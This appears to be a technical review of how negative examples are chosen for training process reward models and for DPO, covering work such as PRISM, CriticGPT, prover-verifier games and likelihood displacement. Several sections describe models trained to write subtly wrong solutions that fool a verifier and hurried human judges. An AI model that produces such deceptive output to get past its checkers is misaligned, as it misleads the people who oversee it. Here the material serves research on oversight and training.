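A solution with a wrong answer can contain many correct steps before its first mistake. Only 14.2% of the solutions in PRM800K reach the right answer, yet 73.1% of the labeled steps are correct. In *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) argue that this imbalance leads judges to accept steps that look plausible but are wrong, especially when the loss treats each step separately. On PRMBench, a test of step-level judgments, a published 7-billion-parameter judge from the Qwen family accepted 95% of the correct steps but also 69% of the wrong ones. The bias is common but not universal, since another judge in their comparison, GenPRM-7B, accepted 52% of the correct steps and rejected 74% of the wrong ones.

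They also calculate what accepting wrong solutions does to Best-of-N. Suppose a judge can only accept or reject a whole solution. Let p be the share of solutions that are right, α the share of wrong solutions it accepts, and β the share of right solutions it rejects. With many samples, the chance that the selected solution is right approaches

p(1 − β) / [p(1 − β) + (1 − p)α].

If 20% of solutions are right and the judge accepts all of them along with half of the wrong ones, this limit is 33%. Accepting only a tenth of the wrong ones raises it to 71%. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that accepting wrong solutions imposes a ceiling, while rejecting right ones only means that more samples are needed. The claim about rejecting right solutions holds only if the judge never accepts a wrong one. When the judge accepts half of the wrong solutions, also rejecting half of the right ones lowers the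 limit from 33% to 20%.

PRISM trains the judge on pairs of steps that follow the same earlier steps. Its step-contrastive loss is the Bradley–Terry loss, with a correct and a wrong next step in place of the chosen and rejected responses. The labels in PRM800K supplied about 26,000 pairs. Temporal lookahead, which uses a later step from the same solution as a negative for the current point, increased this to about 220,000 without new labeling.

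### One solution and three wrong next steps

Maya buys 4 pens at €3 each and 2 notebooks at €5 each, and pays with a €50 note. How much change does she get?

1. The pens cost 4 × 3 = 12.
2. The notebooks cost 2 × 5 = 10.
3. Together they cost 12 + 10 = 22.
4. The change is 50 − 22 = 28.

After step 1, the correct continuation is step 2. A developer could pair it with any of these negatives:

| Kind of negative | Rejected next step | What a judge can use to reject it |
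|---|---|---|
| Random | The triangle's area is 6 × 4 / 2 = 12. | The problem has no triangle |
| Edited | The notebooks cost 2 × 5 = 12. | The multiplication is wrong |
| Lookahead | The change is 50 − 22 = 28. | The solution hasn't reached 22 yet |

Agrawal and colleagues reject random steps as too easy and warn that edits can leave superficial traces. Experiments on captions and stories support both concerns. Agrawal and colleagues also object to negatives that a model writes to fool the judge, because of the extra sampling, filtering or human checks these need rather than their quality.

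Lookahead avoids these problems, but the arithmetic in its rejected step is correct. A judge can therefore learn about the order of an argument from the pair, but not about multiplication. Lookahead can also produce false negatives. It can reject step 2 as the first step, even though working out the price of the notebooks first is a good way to begin. It can also reject step 3 straight after step 1, although this only skips a multiplication that many people would do in their heads.

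The results on PRMBench show a trade-off:

| Training | Wrong steps accepted | Correct steps rejected | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the published Qwen judge | 69.3% | 4.3% | 65.5 |
| Labeled pairs, contrastive loss | 60.6% | 7.2% | 67.3 |
| Lookahead added, each step scored separately | 67.0% | 6.0% | 65.6 |
| Lookahead added, contrastive loss (PRISM) | 47.1% | 12.7% | 68.0 |

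Adding lookahead pairs to contrastive training lowered the acceptance rate for wrong steps by 13 points but raised the rejection rate for correct steps by more than five. The ratio of correct-step to wrong-step acceptance rates still improved from 1.5 to 1.9, so the added pairs did more than lower scores generally. False negatives like those in Maya's problem could explain some of the extra rejections, though the paper doesn't test this.

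PRISM's largest gain over the published judge was 11 points, at detecting circular reasoning. It hardly improved at detecting steps that contradict earlier ones. Most of the 11-point gain appeared with the labeled pairs alone, so lookahead was not its main cause. ProcessBench tests whether a judge can find the first wrong step in a solution. The F1 score there, which combines accuracy on flawed and correct solutions, rose by 0.6 points on one of the two easier problem sets and fell by 0.2 on the other. It fell by 1.3 and 1.9 points on the two harder sets.

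PRISM also treats difficulty in the opposite way to Lightman and colleagues. It discards pairs in which the judge scores the negative higher, on the grounds that they are too hard to learn from reliably, and trains on the remaining pairs from easy to hard. Training used 132,000 of the 220,000 pairs. By the judge's scores, these lookahead pairs were no harder than the labeled pairs without lookahead. The judge already separated 57% of the lookahead pairs by more than half of its scoring range, compared with 58% of the labeled ones.

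A small policy trained with PRISM solved 42.5% of GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, compared with 31.2% when the published Qwen judge supplied the rewards. Results on five other tests ranged from a loss of one point to a gain of six. These results show that PRISM as a whole can help, but no experiment tested whether its lookahead negatives work better than random, edited or adversarial ones.

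### Errors that a program plants and checks

Edits can be less crude than the example in the table. Chi and Wang (2026), in *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, start from a chain of logical steps that a symbolic prover has verified. They change one step and recompute everything after it. In Maya's problem, setting the price of the notebooks to 12 would give a total of 24 and change of 26. The position of the first error is therefore known, and the later steps are consistent with it.

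For most types of error, the prover also confirms that the changed step does not follow from the earlier ones, which excludes false negatives such as a harmless change of order. Chi and Wang translate the correct and damaged chains into ordinary language with the same names and background, so that the wording is less likely to reveal which chain is damaged.

One experiment trained judges on reasoning chains with planted errors and used them to pick the best of eight solutions to logic problems. Average accuracy on seven tests rose from 52.8% to 59.1% with a Llama model and from 56.7% to 61.5% with a Qwen model. The strongest comparison judges reached 57.5% and 61.0%, so the advantage with Qwen is small. The experiment did not compare the planted errors with other negatives built from the same chains.

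The skill transferred only weakly to mathematics. On ProcessBench, the Llama model's average F1 score rose from 4.1 to 10.0 with 5,000 training examples and to 19.2 with 20,000. The Qwen judge that Agrawal and colleagues started from averages about 73. Some of the Llama model's improvement may come from learning to report errors in the required format. Chi and Wang acknowledge that their templates don't cover the full range of mistakes in open-ended reasoning and that the method suits subjects with an explicit logical form.

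### Wrong final answers as a contrast

A developer can also judge a step by what it does to the model's expectation of the final answer. The usual automatic method, Monte Carlo estimation, has a model finish the solution several times from each step and counts how often it gets the right answer. Lee, Hong and Lee (2026), in *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information*, propose a cheaper method, CPMI, which labels steps using the probabilities that a language model gives to right and wrong answers. The label for step s is

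[log p(A | q, s) − log p(A | q)] − average over m of [log p(Ãₘ | q, s) − log p(Ãₘ | q)],

where q is the problem, A the correct answer and Ãₘ one of M wrong answers. Suppose that working out the price of the notebooks doubles the model's probability for €28 and halves it for the wrong answer €26. With that one wrong answer, the label is log 2 + log 2, or 1.39. A filler step such as "Now we can find the answer" might double both probabilities, and its label would be 0.

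Lee and colleagues sample four wrong answers from the model. If the model keeps answering correctly, they make wrong answers by changing an operator or a sign, such as adding 22 to 50 to get €72 instead of subtracting it to get €28. These negatives are final answers used to produce labels, unlike the wrong steps in PRISM. The labels also measure whether a step makes progress towards an answer, not whether the step is true, so a false step that happens to lead to €28 would still get credit.

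In an ablation, they removed parts of the formula and trained a new judge each time:

| Answers used for the labels | AUC on steps | ProcessBench F1 | Best-of-8 on MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct only | 0.42 | 15.5 | 41.6% |
| Wrong only | 0.73 | 24.7 | 40.8% |
| Both | 0.77 | 39.5 | 50.4% |

AUC is the probability that the judge scores a random correct step above a random wrong one, and guessing gives 0.5. The judge trained with labels from the correct answer alone therefore did worse than guessing at telling correct steps from wrong ones.

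The number of wrong answers mattered much less. Using one worked about as well as using four, and gave the best accuracy on MATH. Lee and colleagues suggest that averaging in easier negatives dilutes the signal from the hardest one, but this explanation works only if the single answer is harder than average. The full method's F1 score is 39.5 in the ablation but 34.6 in the main comparison, so differences of a few points in the ablation deserve little weight.

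In that comparison, Monte Carlo estimation produced a judge that scored 27.7, and CPMI needed 16% of Monte Carlo estimation's labeling time. CPMI also beat Monte Carlo estimation by four to seven points on three tests of logical reasoning. The ablation shows that having some wrong answer as a contrast helps, but not that the answer must be plausible, because Lee and colleagues did not try random numbers in place of the model's own mistakes.

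### Inserted and natural bugs

In code, people can plant errors that are harder to notice than a changed sign. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, used such errors to train CriticGPT, a judge from the GPT-4 family that describes the problems it finds in a program. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and described each bug as if they had caught it in review. The researchers asked them to check that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, but didn't enforce this strictly.

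The same contractors then ranked their own description of the bug alongside three model-written critiques. A reward model learned from these rankings and provided the reward for training the critic with reinforcement learning. A fluent, sensible critique that misses a serious planted bug is a hard negative, but the contractor can easily recognise its fault. Raters agreed more often about critiques when they had a description of a planted bug than when they compared critiques of ordinary low-rated code.

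McAleese and colleagues also tested the critic on natural bugs, which are ChatGPT mistakes that a human rater had already noticed. These were easier to find and less severe than the inserted bugs, partly because the set leaves out every bug that the raters missed. Contractors preferred model critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time on inserted bugs, and preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time on natural bugs.

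The researchers also found that CriticGPT learned to omit many types of error that were rarer among the inserted bugs in its training. Without an additional search for longer critiques, it could be less thorough than ChatGPT on natural bugs, although ChatGPT had received much more training. Compared with a version of ChatGPT that had similar training, CriticGPT found more of the natural bugs and made fewer false claims.

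Training on planted bugs nevertheless helped critics with natural ones. Critics trained only on unmodified code did much worse on both kinds in automatic evaluations by GPT-4. The researchers suspect that rankings of critiques were less consistent for unmodified code, which led to a worse reward model. If so, the planted bugs may have helped as much by making the labels reliable as by supplying harder examples.

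They also trained classifiers to recognise altered code, to check whether the editing had left obvious traces. Small models struggled, which suggests that it hadn't. Larger models did better, but this doesn't show whether they detected real bugs or subtle signs that a contractor had edited the code.

### A model trained to deceive the judge

Contractors are expensive, and their mistakes differ from a model's. Asking a model for subtle errors may not work, as Nvidia's developers found, but a developer can train one to produce them. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) did this with reinforcement learning in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, using grade-school problems where a program could check every final answer.

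A large model, the prover, writes solutions in one of two roles. A smaller judge, the verifier, scores them without seeing the answer key. In the helpful role, the prover gets the highest reward for correct solutions that the verifier scores highly. In the sneaky role, it gets the highest reward for incorrect ones. Each round has two stages:

- Train a new verifier to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, using solutions from the original prover and the provers of earlier rounds.
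- Train the prover in both roles against this verifier, until the sneaky solutions score as highly as the helpful ones.

The verifier starts each round from the same weights and trains on the same number of solutions, so any improvement between rounds must come from changes in the solutions. Both the correct and the incorrect solutions change, so the improvement isn't due to the sneaky negatives alone.

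Kirchner and colleagues tested the verifiers by training new provers to fool them. The new provers needed more training to fool verifiers from later rounds. Among verifiers with a hundredth of the prover's pretraining compute, those from the second round onward withstood every attack for 8,000 training steps. Verifiers with a thousandth of the prover's compute remained vulnerable to two of the three kinds of attack until the last of the five rounds. Verifiers as large as the prover did not become more robust, possibly because the sneaky prover could predict their mistakes more easily.

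The choice of reward also mattered. In the main experiments, any solution that the verifier scored below average received a fixed penalty, whichever role had produced it. When an alternative reward gave priority to whether a solution was correct or incorrect as its role required, the verifiers did not become steadily harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues hypothesize that the two roles quickly developed different styles, which let the verifier separate correct from incorrect solutions without checking the mathematics. This would resemble the authorship shortcut that Li and colleagues found with captions. Kirchner and colleagues concede that poor tuning could also explain the result.

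They then gave solutions to people, who had 45 seconds to judge each one. Over the rounds, people became faster and more accurate at judging helpful solutions and less accurate at judging sneaky ones. The finding about sneaky solutions comes from a pilot study with possible design flaws. It suggests that errors that fool a small judge can also fool a hurried person, so a trained prover might replace contractors as a source of planted errors. McAleese and colleagues also proposed using a trained model to plant errors, hoping they would be closer to those that models make naturally.

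### Tasks without an answer key

Most of these methods depend on a check that many tasks lack. Lightman and colleagues needed an answer key to find convincing wrong solutions, and Kirchner and colleagues needed one to reward the prover. Agrawal and colleagues needed human step labels before they could add lookahead. Chi and Wang's method requires a formal proof.

To plant an error by hand, a person only needs to know what they changed. McAleese and colleagues chose this method because they wanted one that would work for long, open-ended tasks. They ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training responses that a rater had called flawless, most of which were not code. Among the responses CriticGPT flagged, reviewers who saw its critique found a serious fault in 24% of cases, compared with 6% when a second rater repeated the assessment without a critique. This is evidence that training on planted bugs carries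 over to other tasks, although the 24% covers only responses that CriticGPT had flagged, and the reviewers had been told where to look.

The transfer was much weaker on difficult competition code. Contractors had to identify which of two solutions passed the tests, and a critique from an early version of the critic did not significantly improve their choices. The failing solutions contained a model's own mistakes, and the researchers had sampled many solutions to get pairs that people found hard to judge.

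A judge that succeeds on familiar problems may fail on harder ones, even when the problems have known answers. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites findings that process reward models typically fail to generalise to mathematics harder than GSM8K and MATH. The judge that Lightman and colleagues trained did transfer to recent school examinations and mathematics contests, where it selected correct answers to 72.9% of 234 questions, compared with 61.3% for choosing the most common answer. Those questions still had definite answers, and the comparison did not test the researchers' method of selecting negatives.

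Labels become doubtful again for AI agents. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that the correctness of a single action is often unclear and has to be estimated from the eventual outcome. An agent that opens an irrelevant file before finding the right one may have acted sensibly, and an agent that fails may have taken many good steps first, so treating every action in a failed attempt as a negative would produce false negatives. A developer who plants a mistake knows its label, but an obvious mistake makes an easy negative. The developer can plant a subtler one, but can't easily check how well it represents the mistakes that agents make, because the only natural mistakes available for comparison are those that somebody has already found.

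## Experiments on language models trained directly on preference pairs

Developers can also train a policy on preference pairs without building a separate reward model. The usual method, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), comes from a 2023 paper of the same name. The trained policy is also a judge, so the rejected responses affect both how it ranks responses and what it writes. Researchers disagree about how much the rejected responses matter and how bad they should be.

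### The reward inside a policy

Suppose a developer trains a policy by reinforcement learning on a reward r(x, y), with a penalty of strength β for moving away from a reference policy π_ref, normally the model before training. The best policy for this objective is

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains how to recover the reward from the policy by rearranging:

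r(x, y) = β log [π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x).

Z(x) depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when two responses to the same prompt compete. Putting this reward into the Bradley–Terry loss gives the DPO loss,

−log σ( β log [π(y⁺ | x) / π_ref(y⁺ | x)] − β log [π(y⁻ | x) / π_ref(y⁻ | x)] ).

The quantity β log(π/π_ref) is called the implicit reward. If β is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of a response, its implicit reward rises by 0.07. Anyone with both models can calculate the implicit reward of any response, including one the policy would never write, and use it to rank responses.

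A policy's probabilities must sum to one, unlike a separate reward model's scores. When training lowers the probability of both responses in a pair, other responses must become more probable, and the pair doesn't determine which ones.

### Better chosen responses or worse rejected ones

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* that the quality of the chosen responses matters most. They started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open model with imitation training but no preference training. They gathered five responses to each of 41,633 UltraFeedback prompts, ranked them with a reward model, and trained policies on different pairings. In AlpacaEval 2, a language model compares the policy's answers with another model's, correcting for length. IFEval checks whether answers follow explicit instructions.

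| Chosen over rejected | AlpacaEval 2 | IFEval | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | 12.7 | 74.3 | 76.8 |
| Best over worst | 36.5 | 77.4 | 80.4 |
| Best over low | 34.5 | 76.9 | 80.8 |
| Best over medium | 34.2 | 76.7 | 80.2 |
| Best over high | 33.6 | 76.0 | 79.0 |
| High over worst | 30.9 | 77.0 | 79.5 |
| Medium over worst | 26.7 | 75.8 | 78.6 |
| Low over worst | 25.8 | 76.5 | 79.3 |

On AlpacaEval 2, raising the quality of the chosen response from low to best added 10.7 points, while lowering that of the rejected response from high to worst added 2.9. On the other two tests, however, the rejected response made slightly more difference than the chosen one (1.4 points against about 1). Pan and colleagues describe the effect of the rejected response as irregular, although on these prompts the worst rejected responses gave the best scores on both AlpacaEval 2 and IFEval, and each improvement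 in the rejected responses lowered the score. A smaller experiment with 4,603 prompts from another collection showed no such trend.

Replacing a low-scoring chosen response with the best one also widens the gap between the chosen and rejected responses. To separate the effect of the wider gap from that of the better chosen response, Pan and colleagues kept the chosen responses fixed and swapped the rejected ones. Widening the average gap from 1.92 to 3.54 on the reward model's scale raised the AlpacaEval 2 score by only 1.4 points. In a set with worse chosen responses, widening it from 1.34 to 4.51 raised the score by 0.8 points. Improving the chosen responses while the gap stayed roughly constant raised the score by 7 to 9 points.

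Their theory explains why the returns diminish. If the chosen responses come from a distribution π_w and the rejected ones independently from π_l, the policy that minimises the DPO loss is

π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) [π_w(y | x) / π_l(y | x)]^(1/β).

This is the density ratio that Li and colleagues derived for reward models, applied here to a policy. Suppose two sources of rejected responses differ only in how often they produce gibberish, which the chosen source almost never produces. The ratio for gibberish is close to zero with either source, so replacing one with the other hardly changes the policy. Pan and colleagues also cite a finding by Khaki and colleagues that pairing the best of several samples with the worst or with a random one gives similar results. On their account, drawing more samples helps mainly because the best sample gets better.

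### Learning from the difference between two weak models

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, claim that a policy can learn from the difference between two responses even when it could already write something better than either. They first tested this on the number of bold section headings in an answer. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct initially averaged 5.9 headings per answer. Training it to imitate answers with three headings reduced the average to 4.4, but DPO with three-heading answers chosen over two-heading ones raised it to 81.1, as the model turned almost every word into a heading. Reversing the labels gave an average of 1.1, and using pairs in which both answers had three headings gave 6.1.

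The policy had learned how the chosen examples differed from the rejected ones, and its outputs went much further in that direction than the chosen examples did. This is useful if the difference is greater accuracy and harmful if it is more headings. DPO could amplify a shortcut in the pairs in the same way.

Their larger experiment also started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct wrote every chosen response and the 1.5-billion-parameter model from the same family wrote every rejected one, with no check that the chosen response was better. Training on these pairs raised the average score on eleven tests from 57.2 to 63.4, while Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct itself averages 57.5. The original Tülu 3 preference data, which used models of up to 72 billion parameters and about $10,000 of labeling by GPT-4o, gave 63.0. The Qwen pairs also matched the original data when the starting model was OLMo-2-7B-SFT,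 with 55.0 against 54.8.

Geng and colleagues then built 21 datasets from every pairing of seven Qwen models. Results improved as the quality gap between chosen and rejected responses widened to about 0.55 on GPT-4o's five-point scale, then levelled off. Gains were smaller when the chosen responses came from a model much weaker than the starting policy, but improving them beyond the policy's own level added little.

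Their theorem explains this for logistic regression, where a model is a direction in a space of many dimensions and its accuracy depends only on its angle to the true direction. Let the cosine of that angle be 0.8 for the student, 0.3 for the better teacher and 0.1 for the worse one. Imitating either teacher would pull the student away from the truth. Preferring the better teacher's labels moves the student along the difference between the teachers' directions, which has a component of 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 towards the truth. Errors that both teachers share cancel in the subtraction. The student improves at first if

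(α_c − α_r)(1 − α₀²) > α₀m,

where α_c, α_r and α₀ are the cosines for the better teacher, the worse teacher and the student, and m measures how far the difference between the teachers lines up with the student's own error. Here the left side is 0.072, so m must be below 0.09. Unrelated directions in a space of many dimensions are nearly at right angles, so m is usually close to zero. Training also has to stop in time, or the student starts to fit the teachers' errors.

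The theorem uses a simpler loss than DPO's, and the errors of real language models are probably related, since the models learn from much of the same text.

### Plausible errors and small revisions

Unlike those two projects, Di, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*, set out to make the rejected responses deceptive. Working on mathematics, they trained a generator, much like Kirchner and colleagues' sneaky prover, to write wrong solutions that a reward model scored well. They used these as the rejected responses and the policy's own correct solutions as the chosen ones. The table gives averages over seven tests for policies that had already been through reinforcement learning (RL).

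| Policy | RL only | DPO with ordinary wrong solutions | DPO with plausible wrong solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.4 | 38.9 | 39.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 32.1 | 28.3 | 32.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.5 | 24.0 | 24.8 |

Plausible negatives scored highest every time, but the gain over RL alone was only 0.2 to 0.6 points, and the abstract's figure of 2.03% does not match these averages. GPQA, a set of four-option science questions, also distorts the comparison with ordinary wrong solutions. The 3B Qwen and Llama policies trained on ordinary negatives scored 21.2% on it, below the 25% expected from guessing, possibly because of a fault in how they gave their answers. Without GPQA, the Llama policy trained on ordinary negatives has the higher average, 28.5 compared with 27.8 for plausible negatives.

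An ablation gives better evidence that plausibility matters. When Di and colleagues applied DPO to the 7B model before any RL, plausible negatives raised its average on five mathematical tests from 33.3 to 34.5. The average was 32.3 with negatives from a generator trained without the reward model's score. It was 27.0 with negatives from a generator that was not required to get the answer wrong, presumably because many of its solutions were correct.

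D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, made close pairs from the other side. Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered 32,000 prompts, and GPT-4-turbo revised each answer with as few changes as possible. The original was the rejected response and the revision the chosen one. They call the method CLAIR. For comparison they built three other datasets from the same prompts:

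- two answers by Llama, with a language model picking the better one;
- two answers by other models, also judged by a language model;
- an answer by Llama as the rejected response and an independent answer by GPT-4-turbo as the chosen one.

CLAIR gave the best results of the four. With the best loss, it raised Llama's score on MixEval-Hard, a general test, by 7.65% and closed 45% of the gap to GPT-4-turbo. The most informative control is the dataset with independent GPT-4-turbo answers, because it has the same kind of rejected response and its chosen responses also come from GPT-4-turbo. CLAIR's advantage over it must therefore come from revision. Since the rejected responses did not change, this is strictly evidence about how close the chosen response should be to a given rejected one.

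The chosen and rejected answers shared only 43% of their distinct tokens on average, little more than the 39% shared by two independent answers by Llama. In the paper's example, the revision corrects a count of Parisian restaurants from two to three, but it also makes the answer longer and adds praise for Paris as a culinary capital. A policy trained on such a pair could learn to add praise as well as to count correctly.

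### The rejected responses that lead to a given target

Won, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Information*, take a different approach to whether rejected responses should be close or distant. They ask which distribution of rejected responses would make DPO arrive at a particular target policy π*. If the chosen responses come from the reference policy, the answer is

π_l(y) ∝ π_ref(y) [π_ref(y) / π*(y)]^β.

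The rejected source should produce what the reference policy produces, with extra weight on whatever the target would produce less often. Suppose the reference policy answers the Moon question correctly 50% of the time, says "27 hours" 40% of the time and talks about boiling water 10% of the time. The developer wants 80%, 10% and 10%. The ideal rejected distributions are:

| Answer | Reference | Target | Ideal rejected, β = 1 | Ideal rejected, β = 0.1 |
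|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 days | 50% | 80% | 16% | 46% |
| 27 hours | 40% | 10% | 80% | 44% |
| Boiling water | 10% | 10% | 5% | 10% |

With β at 1, most of the rejected answers should contain the error that the developer wants to remove. With β at 0.1, a common setting, the ideal distribution of rejected answers is close to the reference policy's, and nearly half of them are correct. The exponent 1/β in Pan and colleagues' formula magnifies small differences between the two sources, so larger differences would overshoot the target.

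Solving Pan and colleagues' formula for π_l when π_w equals π_ref gives Won and colleagues' formula, so the two accounts do not conflict mathematically. This formula is hard to use because a developer who could calculate π*(y) would already have the target policy. Won and colleagues confirmed in small artificial problems that DPO reaches the target under these conditions. Their experiments with real datasets compared forms of the reward but did not vary the rejected responses.

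### How a close pair can make the chosen response less likely

All these formulas describe where training ends if the policy can assign any probability to any response. A real policy computes its probabilities from shared parameters, so making one response less probable can also make similar responses less probable. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) studied cases where the chosen response becomes less probable even though the DPO loss falls, which they call likelihood displacement. The loss still falls as long as the rejected response loses probability faster.

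In experiments with a single prompt and one-word answers, training on a preference pair made the preferred answer less likely. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" over "Never", its probability of "No" dropped from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest, and "Yes" was among the words that became more likely. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" over "No", its probability of "Yes" dropped from 0.99 to 0.03, but the probability moved to harmless variants such as "yes".

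The two Moon answers show how this can happen. They are identical up to "about 27", so those words contribute equally to both probabilities and cancel. The pair first affects the next word, where the policy must prefer "days" to "hours". A language model picks a word by comparing its internal state with a vector for each word. In an example with two features, the vectors could be (2, 1) for "days", (2, 0) for "hours" and (1, 3) for "years". The gradient moves the internal state along the difference between "days" and "hours", which is (0, 1). A step of size 1 then adds 1 to the score of "days", nothing to "hours" and 3 to "years".

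| Total movement of the state | days | hours | years | Odds of days over hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9% | 1% | 10 |
| 1 | 89% | 3% | 7% | 27 |
| 2 | 62% | 0.8% | 37% | 74 |
| 3 | 18% | 0.1% | 82% | 201 |

The odds that DPO trains keep improving even as the policy starts to output that the Moon takes 27 years. If β is 0.1 and we ignore the words that follow, the loss has only fallen from 0.69 to 0.55, so training would continue. This outcome is not inevitable, because in practice training also adjusts the word vectors, which pushes "days" up directly, and other examples mention years.

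A separate reward model trained on this pair alone could also wrongly learn that larger units of time are better. It would still rank the two answers correctly, and the mistake would stay hidden until someone gave it an answer with "years" to score. A policy that has learned the same thing generates that answer itself, so a close pair that is good for training a judge can be bad for training a policy.

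Razin and colleagues measure the risk of displacement with a score called CHES. They sum the model's internal states over the tokens of each response, giving H⁺ for the chosen response and H⁻ for the rejected one, and compute H⁺ · H⁻ − |H⁺|². In UltraFeedback and another dataset, high scores identified the pairs that caused the most displacement, whereas measures based on shared tokens did not. Shared wording is therefore an unreliable guide, although *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) reports that Pal and colleagues had earlier observed that DPO can lose accuracy on pairs whose responses differ by few edits.

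When Razin and colleagues used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, its refusal rate on a safety test fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Training had moved probability from the preferred refusals to answers that complied. Removing the pairs with high CHES scores prevented this. These results contradict a theorem in Pan and colleagues' paper that DPO does not change the probability of a response that never appears in the data.

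Won and colleagues argue that displacement is not always a fault, because learning varied preferences requires a policy to spread its probability more widely, which lowers the probability of the responses it originally favoured. Their variant of DPO that raises the probability of chosen responses did worse than ordinary DPO on WildBench, a test of open-ended instructions, but better on average on factual and multiple-choice questions.

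### Repairs to the loss

Several researchers have tried to stop displacement by changing the loss rather than the pairs. Pal and colleagues add a penalty whenever the chosen response's probability falls below its probability under the reference model. Others add an imitation term for the chosen response, but in their refusal experiment, Razin and colleagues found this less effective than filtering the pairs.

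Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, trace the problem to the rejected response's place in the denominator. A policy can push the DPO loss towards zero just by making that response ever less probable. Their Bounded-DPO replaces its probability with the mixture

λπ(y⁻ | x) + (1 − λ)π_ref(y⁻ | x).

With λ at 0.5, this never falls below half the reference probability, so suppressing the rejected response can add at most log 2 to the log ratio. Any further increase has to come from making the chosen response more likely. Cho and colleagues prove that, for a single pair and a steadily falling loss, the chosen response keeps at least half of its reference probability. In the simplified Moon example, the probability of "days" could not drop below 45%.

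Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *BPO*, replace the gap between the implicit rewards, r⁺ − r⁻, with

min(r⁺, −αr⁻),

where α is a constant between 0 and 1. This quantity grows only if the weaker of the two changes improves, so a policy can't make up for a falling chosen response by suppressing the rejected one.

Both repairs scored higher than DPO, though the gains are smaller than the headline figures. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 74.3 on IFEval with Bounded-DPO and 72.7 with DPO, in one run each. That difference is within the uncertainty of a test with 541 prompts. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 46.7 on five mathematical tests with BPO and 41.0 with DPO. The gain of 11.7 points in the abstract is measured from the untrained model's average of 35.0. Most of the 5.7-point lead over DPO comes from AIME 2024, where BPO solved nine of the 30 problems and DPO solved two. On the other four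 tests, the average lead is 1.2 points. BPO averaged 44.5 when it used the same logistic loss as DPO.

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues choose the loss according to how the policy's answers compare with those in its training data. About 80% of the chosen responses in UltraFeedback come from models weaker than Llama-3-8B-Instruct, so training that model to make them more probable could damage it. One version of their loss, −σ(r⁺) + σ(r⁻), raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. Another lowers both but still widens the gap between them, which makes sense when the policy already writes better answers than the data contain.

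### The policy's own responses as negatives

On-policy negatives contain the policy's real mistakes, but in one setting they add almost nothing to training. Pan and colleagues kept the chosen responses fixed and sampled a new rejected response from the current policy at each step. When β is small, the DPO gradient is roughly β/2 times the gradient of the chosen response's log-probability minus that of the rejected response's. The rejected term averages to zero over the policy's own samples because the probabilities of all responses must sum to one. The remaining update is close to imitation of the chosen responses. On UltraFeedback, this form of DPO scored 37.6 on AlpacaEval 2 and plain imitation scored 35.8, and the two differed by less than one point on each of the other four tests.

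The cancellation depends on using the policy's samples without selection. In another experiment, Pan and colleagues selected on-policy responses by quality and added them to existing data as rejected responses. With good chosen responses, a mixture containing 10% on-policy data raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 34.5 to 39.4, and 20% gave 39.2. With poor chosen responses, 10% raised it from 25.8 to 27.7. GSM8K scores also improved slightly, but the score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell from 58.6 to 56.7 with good chosen responses.

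The gain of nearly five points is larger than any Pan and colleagues got by making the rejected responses worse, and it fits poorly with their conclusion that rejected responses matter little. A rejected response's quality may matter less than whether the policy would have written it. They did not try proportions above 20%, citing earlier reports that too much on-policy data makes training unstable.

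Large gains don't require on-policy data, since both responses in Geng and colleagues' best dataset came from other models. On-policy negatives are also not always better. Di and colleagues got better results with plausible errors from a separate generator than with ordinary on-policy wrong solutions, but the two sets differed in both their source and the kind of error, so the improvement can't be attributed to either one alone.

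### Comparisons on equal terms

Pan and colleagues and Geng and colleagues disagree less than they seem to. They used the same starting model and the same loss, and both found that widening the quality gap between chosen and rejected responses stops helping much beyond some point, and that poor chosen responses limit the gain. They differ on how far better chosen responses continue to help. Pan and colleagues' best pairs brought the policy to 36.5 on AlpacaEval 2, and Geng and colleagues reached 36.1 with chosen responses from a 3B model. This is evidence against the idea that the chosen responses cap the policy's performance, though not conclusive, because Geng and colleagues had 271,000 prompts to Pan and colleagues' 41,633.

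Findings on hard negatives seem to conflict partly because a rejected response can be "close" to the chosen one in quality or can merely look as good. Pan and colleagues' highest-ranked rejected responses are close in quality, so DPO teaches the policy to avoid good answers. Di and colleagues' rejected solutions look good but have wrong answers, so suppressing them carries less risk. Geng and colleagues saw an extreme case of the problem with pairs close in quality when they used a 72B model's responses as chosen and a 32B or 14B model's as rejected. Both the chosen and the rejected responses lost probability during training, and the policy became worse than before.

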